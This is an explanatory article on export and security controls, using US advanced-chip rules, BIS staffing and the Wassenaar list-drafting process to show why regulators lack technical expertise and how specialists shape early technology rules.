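# Why regulators lack technical expertise and how specialists shape early technology rules

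## What export and security controls are and who writes them

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before an item or know-how goes to a foreign country or person. States have always restricted trade in war goods, but *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) traces permanent peacetime controls only to the years between the world wars. Before then, governments mostly seized "contraband" during a war and stopped when it ended. Today they use export controls chiefly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from states and groups they consider dangerous, and to support their foreign policy.

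The hard cases in export control are dual-use items, which are goods, programs and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The category dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius sorted goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war, and those useful in both war and peace. Officials can recognise a tank without an engineer's help, but a laser or processor that worries a defence ministry may differ from one in an ordinary office by a single number on a data sheet.

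Governments also write security controls on imports. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department prohibited certain sales and imports of internet-connected vehicles with hardware or software tied to China or Russia, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, also controls American exports of dual-use items.

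### One processor, from list to licence

A California company that wants to sell a fast data-centre processor to a buyer in China must first check whether the chip is on a control list, the official list of items that need permission, which describes each item in technical terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the American one, the Commerce Control List. Its ten categories range from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, and the official definitions in BIS's *Part 772* divide each category into equipment, test and production gear, materials, software and technology. Advanced processors are in entry 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment.

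Evans distinguishes the product a firm sells from the item, which is a piece of text on a control list. For example, a firm may sell an infrared camera, while the matching text on the EU list describes imaging cameras with a certain kind of detector array, sensitive to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. Because the list does not name the firm's product, somebody has to decide whether the camera fits the text. The exporter judges first, then a licensing officer, then a customs officer at the border, and they can read the same words differently.

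For processors the match is mostly arithmetic. The entry has control parameters, measurable properties such as speed or range that decide whether an item is on the list, and each parameter has a threshold, the value at which the rule begins to apply. The main parameter in 3A090 is "total processing performance". The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

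total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter adds this up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because industry data sheets count each such operation as two. Suppose the imaginary chip can do 400 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is 2 × 400 × 8 = 6,400, which is above the threshold of 4,800, so the chip is on the list.

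Slowing the chip down might not get it off the list. At 280 trillion operations a second, its score falls to 4,480, but the entry also covers chips that score 1,600 or more if their "performance density", roughly the score per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. A companion paragraph, 3A090.b, covers chips of this speed with densities as low as 1.6. An exclusion note, which states what the entry does not cover, exempts chips that score under 4,800 and that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as slower gaming chips, but it does not exempt this company's chip.

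Whether a company needs a licence, the government's permission for a particular export, depends on the destination and the buyer as well as on whether the item is on the list. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored the licence requirement in November 2026 for advanced chips exported to three groups of countries, including China. It also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, though buyers in those five countries can be exempt if they have American parent companies. In July, BIS had given the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies access to such chips without a licence (BIS, 2026).

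The buyer in this case is in China, so the company applies to BIS. According to GAO, BIS screens the application against its watch lists and may check that the foreign buyer is reliable. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each agency recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of interagency bodies. One of these, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, consists of officials at assistant-secretary level who decide by majority vote. BIS then records the result.

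Reviewers start from refusal under a "presumption of denial" and weigh each application on its facts under "case-by-case review". Exports of advanced chips to China faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some of them to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000, has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and was already on sale in the United States. The company must also certify, among other things, that the export will not delay American orders, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply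 when refusal is not the default. The formula in 3A090 did not change, but the new review policy probably matters more to the company than any small adjustment to the formula would.

Approval can come with conditions, and the agencies have disagreed about them. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed conditions after everyone had agreed on them, without consulting anyone. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions.

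### When a conversation is an export

A company can break export control rules without shipping anything, because the rules also cover "technology", which means the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), lists written and oral communications among the forms technology can take, along with blueprints, formulae and manuals.

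The legal meaning of "export" is just as wide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers shipments and transmissions out of the country, and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* counts spoken and written exchanges as release, along with a foreign person's inspection of an item if it reveals controlled know-how. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a Californian physics laboratory, adds hands-on training with controlled equipment. So an engineer who emails the processor's design files to a partner in Shanghai is exporting. So is one who explains the same design in California to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, and the company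 may need a licence for that conversation.

Most ordinary science falls outside the regulations because they exclude publicly available information and "fundamental research", apart from some encryption code, as Buffalo State's *Applicable regulatory agencies* explains to the university's researchers. But a specialist who wants to advise on rules and has inside knowledge of a controlled technology may need permission to explain it to a foreign official.

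### Four regimes, and the laws that give them force

If only one country controls a machine tool, the buyer can order it from another. States therefore coordinate through export control regimes, groups of states that agree on common control lists and apply them through national law. There are four main ones:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, and dual-use items that could help to make a nuclear weapon.
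- The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could go into chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the technology behind them.

Wassenaar reaches furthest into ordinary commerce. Its dual-use list has more than 1,000 items, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*. Its 42 member states decide everything by consensus, after national delegations have negotiated the technical wording in the Experts Group. Their commitments are political, with no treaty and no formal means of enforcement, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and a refusal by one does not oblige the others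 to refuse. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, had more power. France, for example, needed CoCom's approval to sell a controlled computer to China, Evans writes.

A regime's list does not bind companies until a state writes it into national law. Members copy the text almost word for word, and by general understanding they may add items but not remove them. Adoption can be slow. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2013 to control certain surveillance and intelligence-gathering tools, but BIS did not propose matching American rules until May 2015. States also act without waiting for a regime. Wassenaar members had not reached consensus on quantum computing by the end of 2024, so individual governments were writing their own controls. The United States also added entry 3A090 on its own.

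### Who writes the American rules

BIS issues the American regulations on dual-use items and regularly works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State on new controls. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls also licenses exports of items on the separate munitions list.

The agency that issues a rule does not always write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a chip rule in November 2026, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Neither is among the three departments that regularly review licences alongside BIS. A chip engineer who had spent that autumn explaining data centres to BIS might not have reached the people writing the rule.

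### Proposed, interim final and final rules

The kind of rule determines when people can comment. Under the procedure called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, which has no legal force, takes written comments, and then issues a binding final rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed this procedure for the definitions of "export" and "release" above. It first published a draft, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and issued the final text in June 2016. An interim final rule takes effect without a prior published draft, and the agency invites comments afterwards.

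The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may choose among these forms. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft first, and it also relies on a general exemption for military and foreign affairs. It can go straight to a final rule, as it did with the new review policy for China in January 2026. The big chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 were both interim final rules, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. The November 2026 rule was also an interim final rule, and it took effect on the day of publication, 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

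Comments on a proposed rule can change it before anyone has to obey it, but comments on an interim final rule arrive after officials have committed themselves to it and firms have started changing their business to comply. Outsiders who want to influence the first version of an interim final rule therefore have to reach its writers before publication, usually without seeing a draft.

Errors in a rule take effect with the rest of it. In January 2025 BIS published an interim final rule with a licence table whose first line applied a control to all of 3A090 "except 3A090.a", the paragraph on the most powerful chips. The control should have applied to 3A090.a. Another section of the regulations stated the requirement correctly, but BIS did not correct the table until February, after the first compliance date had passed. Disputes over substance take longer to resolve. The AI Diffusion Rule, also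 published in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not remove most of the text until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes a long period in between when it was unclear which parts still applied.

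### Three assumptions under every control

Evans finds that every export control system rests on the same three assumptions: that a state can define the items to control, that it can identify who should not receive them, and that it can stop the transfer. Control lists depend on the first assumption, licensing on the second, and compliance work, such as customs checks and penalties, on the third. All three are partly claims about technology, which a lawyer or diplomat cannot test alone.

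Each of these can fail. The Australia Group controls genetically modified organisms that contain disease-related sequences from listed microbes, but a new organism might prove dangerous without any of those sequences, and nobody can define a danger in advance if it becomes apparent only after release. A state also cannot take back a shipment from a recipient, and military equipment may work for decades while alliances change. Stopping the transfer can be impossible. The Australia Group includes the tetanus bacterium on a warning list but acknowledges in a footnote that it is found everywhere. The listing at least lets officials notice when somebody trades in it.

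A newer difficulty is that the imaginary processor could sit in a data centre in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents its computing power over the internet. The rule of November 2026 therefore requires a licence when the exporter knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. At 6,400 units a chip, 1,875 chips reach that figure. Customs officers cannot see at the border who will use the chips, so the control depends on what exporters and data-centre operators know about their customers.

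## Why rule writers fall behind the technology

Export Administration, a small part of BIS, writes most American dual-use controls. Its staff also review licence applications and work with the four regimes. They fall behind mostly for ordinary reasons, such as workload, pay and turnover, which would hold back a good engineer in the job as much as a lawyer.

### More applications, the same number of posts

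GAO compared BIS's workload with its staffing over about a decade. Export Administration had 217 funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, the licence applications BIS processed each year rose from 24,782 to 37,943, or from about 114 to 174 per post. Yearly additions to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that face special licence requirements, rose from 185 to 465, while requests to classify a product fell by a third. The per-post figures are rough because many of the staff do not handle licences.

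The same officials write rules and review license applications. Each application has a legal deadline of 90 days and a company waiting for the answer. Officials face less pressure to read up on a new kind of processor, so they probably put that off when time is short.

Extra applications bring in no extra money, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for a licence. The bureau can hire only when Congress provides the money. Congress doubled BIS's budget between 2013 and 2024, a rise of about half after inflation, and the bureau gained 182 posts. Of these, 104 went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, 76 went to enforcement, and only one went to Export Administration.

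BIS last wrote a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. The plan recommended how staffing should grow from fiscal 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the budget requests for those years. Officials could not say more about its use because the employees who had worked on it had left. Officials also told GAO that unstable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. In March 2024, BIS produced a document that called for more enforcement and technical experts, but it did not give GAO the model behind the numbers. The Commerce Department has accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

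### Pay and hiring

The top salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. A senior AI researcher at a leading company can earn several times that. Federal hiring took about 101 days on average in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80, according to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. At BIS, some of the files relevant to a licence are in classified systems, so a new reviewer may also need a security clearance.

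Slow hiring explains less of the gap at BIS than a lack of funded posts does. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the bureau's 585 funded posts were vacant, about 9 percent. This low vacancy rate does not rule out pay as a problem, since it does not account for better-qualified people who never applied.

BIS has worked around the problem by using emergency money for Ukraine to create 57 temporary posts and later moving 56 of them into permanent vacancies.

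### Knowledge that sits in firms

William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, explains the gap in *Management Matters*, a 2026 column for the Washington think tank CSIS. Many high-tech products are on sale for only a few years, and the people who understand them are those who develop and make them. BIS has competent specialists in the sectors it controls, he writes, but they do not work in the laboratories and factories, so they have to learn from company employees.

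An engineer who leaves a chip company for BIS arrives with current knowledge, which becomes a little more outdated each month. Within a few years, the products the engineer worked on are off the market.

Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, note that many career officials stayed at BIS for decades. An official who has spent twenty years on control lists may know little about the latest memory chip, but will know how exporters' lawyers read a particular phrase, or which country objected the last time somebody proposed it. BIS can update its knowledge of products by talking to companies, but it cannot get the history of past rules from them, or at least not a neutral account.

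One of the bureau's offices formally surveys whole sectors to gather facts from industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* describes two surveys begun that year, which covered munitions and the chemicals that go into medicines. These surveys would not have helped anyone drafting a rule on processors.

### Departures since 2025

BIS lost much of its institutional memory in a little over a year. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by TTNews in April 2026, reports that the bureau's head count has fallen by 101 people, or 19 percent, since 2024, based on Office of Personnel Management figures. Bloomberg's reporters also checked LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website and interviewed people who knew of the changes. They found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees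 had left. Ten of its twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. Nine of the senior officials who left had been at the bureau for at least ten years.

Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on dual-use regulations, was among the first to go, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Eileen Albanese, a former director of the office for national security controls, was also leaving. Eric Longnecker, who oversaw work on controls for emerging technologies, left that spring, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senior BIS Tech Security Official Leaves Agency* (2025). The supply-chain office that had received most of the new posts also lost people. Sherman's *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (2026) cites a report that the administration had pushed out two of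 the office's key officials, and one of Bloomberg's sources said about half of a group of roughly 85 had gone.

Fewer applications arrived in the same period, and BIS processed about 30,500 in 2025. If Export Administration was down to some 175 people, that is about 174 applications each, the same as in 2023.

The administration sees the departures differently. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The person also said BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. At the end of that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was still asking BIS in a letter how many employees had left and how many it had replaced (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter also mentions a loss of roughly 20 percent, but for the whole Commerce Department.

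New recruits to these posts cannot quickly replace the lost experience. Timura and Toussaint, who advise exporters at a law firm, observe that BIS now issues fewer rules and prefers shorter, less technical ones. They see an opportunity for their clients, because officials less attached to the old system may listen to new ideas, but they also warn that simpler rules may cover far more transactions. Writing a precise control parameter takes an expert, and a drafter without one can write a broader rule instead.

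### Less contact with industry

If companies hold the knowledge of new products, an agency that stops talking to them will fall behind even if nobody resigns. In a CSIS column, Reinsch accuses the current leaders of BIS of telling staff not to maintain contact with private industry, cutting back outreach and training, not scheduling the bureau's long-standing annual conference, and letting its technical advisory committees lie dormant. Reinsch is a critic of these leaders and ran the bureau in another era, but others describe the same change. Timura and Toussaint write that BIS has curtailed communication between its staff and industry, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found in November that the Commerce Department was still engaging less with companies while it stressed enforcement.

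The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, says in its annual report that it answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, and that its licensing officers worked directly with applicants. Both accounts can be true, because an official who tells a company whether it needs a licence learns very little about what that company will be making in two years.

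The contact that remains may also favour particular firms. According to Reinsch, the only reliable way to speed up a licence application is for a senior executive to meet the under secretary in person. Several companies in a survey by the same think tank had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Small companies can seldom afford that, so officials hear less about their products.

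The limits extend to dealings with foreign governments. Reinsch writes that BIS has restricted staff travel and said it would not attend Wassenaar meetings or carry out Wassenaar decisions. American list writers used to learn at those meetings how other countries' engineers would define the same item.

### Licensing delays as evidence

Companies complain mostly about delay, and some blame a lack of expertise. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, CSIS surveyed export compliance managers from January to March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from semiconductor companies. More than half reported average review times above 180 days, double the legal limit. Respondents complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had too few staff with enough technical knowledge of semiconductors, and several said that it had been a model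 agency until recently.

The sample is small and far from neutral. Three industry associations distributed the survey, firms with a grievance were more likely to answer, and 94 percent of respondents were large companies. CSIS acknowledges these limits. The US-China Business Council, a larger trade group whose members also want licences, reports something similar in *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Only 30 percent of its respondents thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for other export control agencies such as the Department of Energy.

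BIS reports that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, which it calls about the same as the 60 days of 2024. Critics compare it with the 38 days of 2023. On BIS's numbers, most of the slowdown came before the departures of 2025, so the departures cannot have caused it. But the average leaves out applications that are still pending, and some from the Business Council's members had been pending for one to two years. The average also covers every industry, from firearms to supercomputers, while the CSIS survey mostly reached chip companies, many of which sell to China.

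Licensing delays are a poor measure of a regulator's technical knowledge. Respondents told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the last stage, waiting for the leadership to settle its policy. Bloomberg's sources said that the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. If the sources are right, an application can be stuck long after an engineer has understood it, and hiring more engineers would not end the delay.

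### Where the new money goes

BIS's budget has been unstable, as its officials told GAO. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency funds, or 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Democratic senators called the decision illegal. Congress then increased BIS's funding to $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, includes $414.2 million for the bureau.

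Few of the new posts that BIS requested for fiscal year 2027 would go to people who write rules. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise the number of enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and to add 38 posts for engineers and other technical experts in Export Administration, or about one expert for every ten new enforcement posts. Even these experts would mainly support enforcement, by assessing the goods in a case and determining whether they needed a licence. They would also appear as technical witnesses in criminal trials, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

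Kessler argues that enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle, and that companies used to treat penalties as a cost of doing business. BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. An engineer who spends a year on smuggling cases will also learn where a rule's wording is weak, but someone still needs time to rewrite it.

### The EU AI Office and the US Congress

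New agencies have this problem too. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff against a goal of 140, a shortfall of about 11 percent, close to BIS's vacancy rate a year earlier. The total includes lawyers, policy officers and administrators as well as technical specialists. The Act lets the office demand documents from AI companies and evaluate their models itself, so it depends less than BIS's rule writers do on companies' willingness to share information.

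Legislators are further from the technology than either agency. To help them, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. A board of members of Congress, split evenly between the parties, chose the subjects. Staff worked with panels of outside specialists and wrote reports that set out options without recommending one. The office published about 750 reports, including one on export controls in 1994. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's own costs. Critics also complained that its studies, which could take a year or two, often arrived too late for the vote.

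Nothing has directly replaced Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings, and the National Academies conduct longer studies under contract. GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Together, these bodies have more specialists than the old office did. But the old office also had a board of legislators who chose what it studied, which gave members some reason to read the results, and none of these bodies has one.

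Congressional staff have noticed the lack of expertise. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, surveyed senior staff for *State of the Congress* (2017). About 81 percent said access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with it. Only 6 percent were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and debate policy, a problem that more reports would do little to solve.

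### The Collingridge dilemma

Staffing may not be the only problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that regulators face a dilemma however well resourced they are. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car. When a British Royal Commission examined it in the early twentieth century, its main worry was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Later generations knew about the deaths, fumes and traffic jams, but they already lived in cities built for cars.

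The dilemma describes a real tendency, but neither half always holds. Specialists sometimes have early knowledge that regulators lack. In 1974, biologists learning to splice genes between organisms called for a pause in some of their own experiments, before any accident had happened and before most officials had heard of the technique. American guidelines followed in 1976, and the government relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. The specialists could not predict everything, but they knew enough to write a cautious first rule that was easy to loosen.

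Regulators can also control a technology after it is entrenched, though it is harder. Cars were already deeply entrenched when BIS banned Chinese and Russian software and hardware from connected vehicles. The ban covers software from model year 2027 and hardware from model year 2030, presumably because a carmaker can change code faster than it can change suppliers. Kessler told Congress that several manufacturers had already decided to remove such technology from their American cars.

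Export control officials lack some information that nobody has and some that only companies have. Nobody can say which use of quantum computers will matter most to armies in 2040, and hiring more engineers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not change that. But the companies that build the machines know quite well what they expect to sell in three years, and officials can ask them. In 2018, Congress tried to make BIS act early by passing the Export Control Reform Act, which requires the bureau to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS began asking the public for comments that November. Much of this work requires information that only companies have, so it depends on the industry contacts that BIS has since cut back.

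Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. BIS can withdraw a rule quickly, but by then the rule may already have caused others considerable work. In September 2025, on one day's notice, BIS extended licence requirements to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on certain restricted lists. It suspended this "affiliates rule" about a month later. By then exporters had already had to start investigating who owned their customers, which was hardest for small firms without compliance departments.

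### How much of the gap is a political choice

Despite the criticism, Reinsch says that BIS still has competent specialists. Officials from the three departments that review its licences also sit on its steering committee for emerging technologies and help develop control parameters. The government as a whole knows much more about lasers or reactors than BIS does.

US agencies do not always share what they know. Energy Department officials told GAO that they were sometimes unaware that BIS had written a report on a foreign buyer, because BIS kept these reports on a separate classified website that few of them could access. Reviewers from other agencies admitted that they had at times recommended refusing a licence only to trigger the formal dispute procedure, in which everyone sees the information. Better computer systems would fix some of this without additional staff.

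The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long reduced its distance from industry by stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they see the equipment every day. It rotates them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. It also recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. BIS could not station inspectors at all of the thousands of exporters it deals with, and the law bars it from charging for licences, though Congress could change that law.

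Officials can also have expertise available and not act on it. According to Bloomberg's sources, career staff warned Kessler before the affiliates rule came out that it would be difficult to implement. China soon announced sweeping limits on American access to rare earth magnets and cited the rule as part of its justification. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account, including the warning. If it is accurate, BIS issued the rule despite its own staff's warning.

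Political leaders have reasons for keeping their distance from career staff and industry. BIS's annual report says the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and describes this as rubber-stamping. Between April and December 2025, BIS granted 16. Officials who believe their predecessors were too obliging to exporters will not be keen to meet exporters more often. That caution is defensible in licensing, where the company wants something from the agency, but it is a much weaker reason to write technical definitions without consulting an engineer.

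The policy may be changing. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes a bureau that was relatively inactive for a year and a half, then signalled that more rules were coming. The chip rule followed in November 2026, though its text came from outside the bureau.

### Questions to ask about an agency

Budget documents, audits and a few conversations with staff will usually answer these:

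- How many cases does each technical post handle, and how many did it handle ten years ago?
- How many engineers and scientists work on writing rules, leaving out those who only process licences or support enforcement?
- When did the agency last write a workforce plan, and does its current budget request follow it?
- How many of the senior technical posts have changed hands in the past two years?
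- May a staff engineer ring up an engineer at a company, or visit a factory, without a political appointee's permission?
- Who wrote the last major rule, and did the agency's own specialists see the draft in time to change it?
- If a specialist objects to a draft on technical grounds, does anyone have to reply?

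## How an international control list entry is drafted

Most entries on national control lists start as proposals in one of the four regimes, and the Wassenaar Arrangement makes the most changes. A Wassenaar proposal takes at least a year to become law. Evans described the procedure in detail in 2014, and later accounts differ on some dates and numbers.

### Where proposals come from

Only a government can submit a change to the list, but a licensing officer, a defence ministry or a company can suggest one. The officer may notice that companies keep misreading an entry, the ministry may find that a new component falls outside every definition, or the company may need licences for a product that its foreign competitors sell freely.

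Proposals to add items usually come from defence ministries and intelligence agencies, while proposals to remove them tend to start with companies. Most proposals would modify an existing entry. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), the encryption part of the dual-use list had become so long and complicated by 2016 that officials found it hard to negotiate amendments, so members restructured it without intending to change its scope. Expertise France's *Updating the control lists*, a training script from a French state agency, gives examples from the munitions list. Members replaced phrases such as "adapted for war use" because they were too subjective, and they dropped performance limits from one entry so that it covered all diesel engines specially designed for submarines.

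In countries with large high-tech industries, companies often have established links with the officials who negotiate. In the United States, companies, academics and non-profits could put forward ideas through the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees, though Reinsch says the committees are now dormant. For parts of the list that seldom change, an email or phone call to the right office can be enough to start a proposal.

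Before submitting a proposal, a government has to judge its chances of being accepted. Officials look for earlier attempts at the same change and the reasons they failed, and they try to predict how the new wording would affect industries in other countries. They also consider timing, because some states have vetoed every change in a given year to make a wider political point. A specialist can help with the first two of these tasks before a draft exists.

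### The form and the criteria

The Wassenaar proposal form has thirteen parts, several of which match the criteria for adding an item to the dual-use list. The item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the arrangement, whether governments can control its export in practice, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively.

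Evans quotes the technical justification from a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, which produce their beam inside a thin glass fibre. Factories use these lasers to cut and weld metal, but the proposing government worried about dazzle weapons, which overwhelm a person's eyesight or a sensor with bright light. In the table, only the technical justification comes from the proposal. The other rows illustrate what its drafter would have had to supply.

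| Part of the form | Content for fibre lasers |
|---|---|
| Submitting country | The government sponsoring the change |
| Title | "Fibre lasers", the everyday name, which need not appear in the list itself |
| Current text | The existing laser entry, word for word |
| Proposed text | New wording built on measurable properties, such as wavelength, output power and efficiency |
| Background | Industrial lasers have become small enough for a soldier to carry |
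| Technical justification | The lasers are light, small and efficient enough to run on batteries, so they could make a credible portable dazzle weapon. They endanger the naked eye at hundreds of metres to kilometres, and dazzle people using magnifying sights or image intensifiers from further away |
| Major or key element | Why the weapon depends on this laser and could not use an uncontrolled one |
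| Foreign availability | Makers of comparable lasers outside the member states, and the power they offer |
| Controllability | How many makers and buyers there are, and whether a licensing officer can tell the models apart |
| Controlled by another regime? | A check of the other lists; the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers some lasers that can separate isotopes |
| Consequential changes? | Edits to related entries, such as those on laser software and technology |
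| Proposed review date | A year in which to look at the entry again |
| Other information | Test results, data sheets and market figures |

The drafter still has to turn the justification into the proposed text. The justification gives a hazard distance of "hundreds of metres to kilometres", but a licensing officer needs an output power in watts. A laser safety engineer can work out the power from the wavelength and the spread of the beam. A manufacturer can then say how many ordinary welding machines would exceed it.

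A government that wants to remove or narrow an entry usually argues that the entry no longer meets the criteria. Until 2012 the list covered every five-axis machine tool, which can cut complicated shapes. Members then limited the entry to high-precision machines because the technology had improved and countries outside the arrangement were selling it, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's presentation. In December 2025 members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

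### From early spring to December

In Evans's account, governments upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. The secretariat in Vienna compiles the history of each entry, including the reasons for past changes, and national officials work out their positions. The Experts Group then meets for two weeks in June. It sorts the proposals, sets up technical working groups for the difficult ones and takes counter-proposals. The meeting ends with a poll of each state's position on each proposal.

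Much of the bargaining happens over the summer, when delegations meet informally or in pairs to look for parameters and values that everyone can accept. The working groups report to the autumn meeting. If every state there agrees, the text goes to the plenary as a "conditional agreement". If not, members drop the proposal or postpone it to the next year. An unwritten rule limits discussion of a proposal to three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

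Expertise France, in a script from 2019 or later, gives a different calendar. Governments submit proposals at the start of the year, and the Experts Group meets in April, June and September. Votes in June are informal, and the binding vote comes in September. The General Working Group, which deals with policy, then considers the list before the December plenary. If this calendar still holds, a specialist who hears of a proposal when it circulates may have only weeks to study it before the first meeting.

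The number of proposals also seems to have grown. In 2014, Evans gave an average of roughly 60 a year, and Expertise France gives about 100. Brockmann, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a yearbook chapter from the research institute SIPRI, counts 105 for 2022. Some of the difference may be due to how each source counts editorial changes. To cover 105 proposals in the six weeks of yearly discussion that Evans mentions, the Experts Group would have to get through three or four each working day, though working groups can divide the work. Few delegates can know all of those subjects well, so a short, accurate note from a specialist may be very useful to them.

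An entry that delegates discuss in spring may not bind exporters until well into the following year, so they also have to forecast where the technology will be by then.

People in export control often call list writing technical and licensing political. Evans finds this distinction misleading, though somewhat useful because it lets engineers negotiate away from political attention. A technically sound definition can still restrict mainly one country's manufacturers. When members changed how they measured machine-tool accuracy, they based the new threshold on data from real machines and tried to keep the scope of the control about the same. That probably made the change easier to accept for countries with large machine-tool industries.

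### Who is in the room

Wassenaar meetings are for governments. In 2017, the officials who presented recent list changes came from Britain's Export Control Joint Unit, the French prime minister's services, the French defence ministry and the German licensing agency. A government may add an outside specialist to its delegation, as the United States did when members renegotiated their entry on intrusion software. Specialists outside the delegation can only advise it from home. Non-member states get a technical briefing on changes that members have already made.

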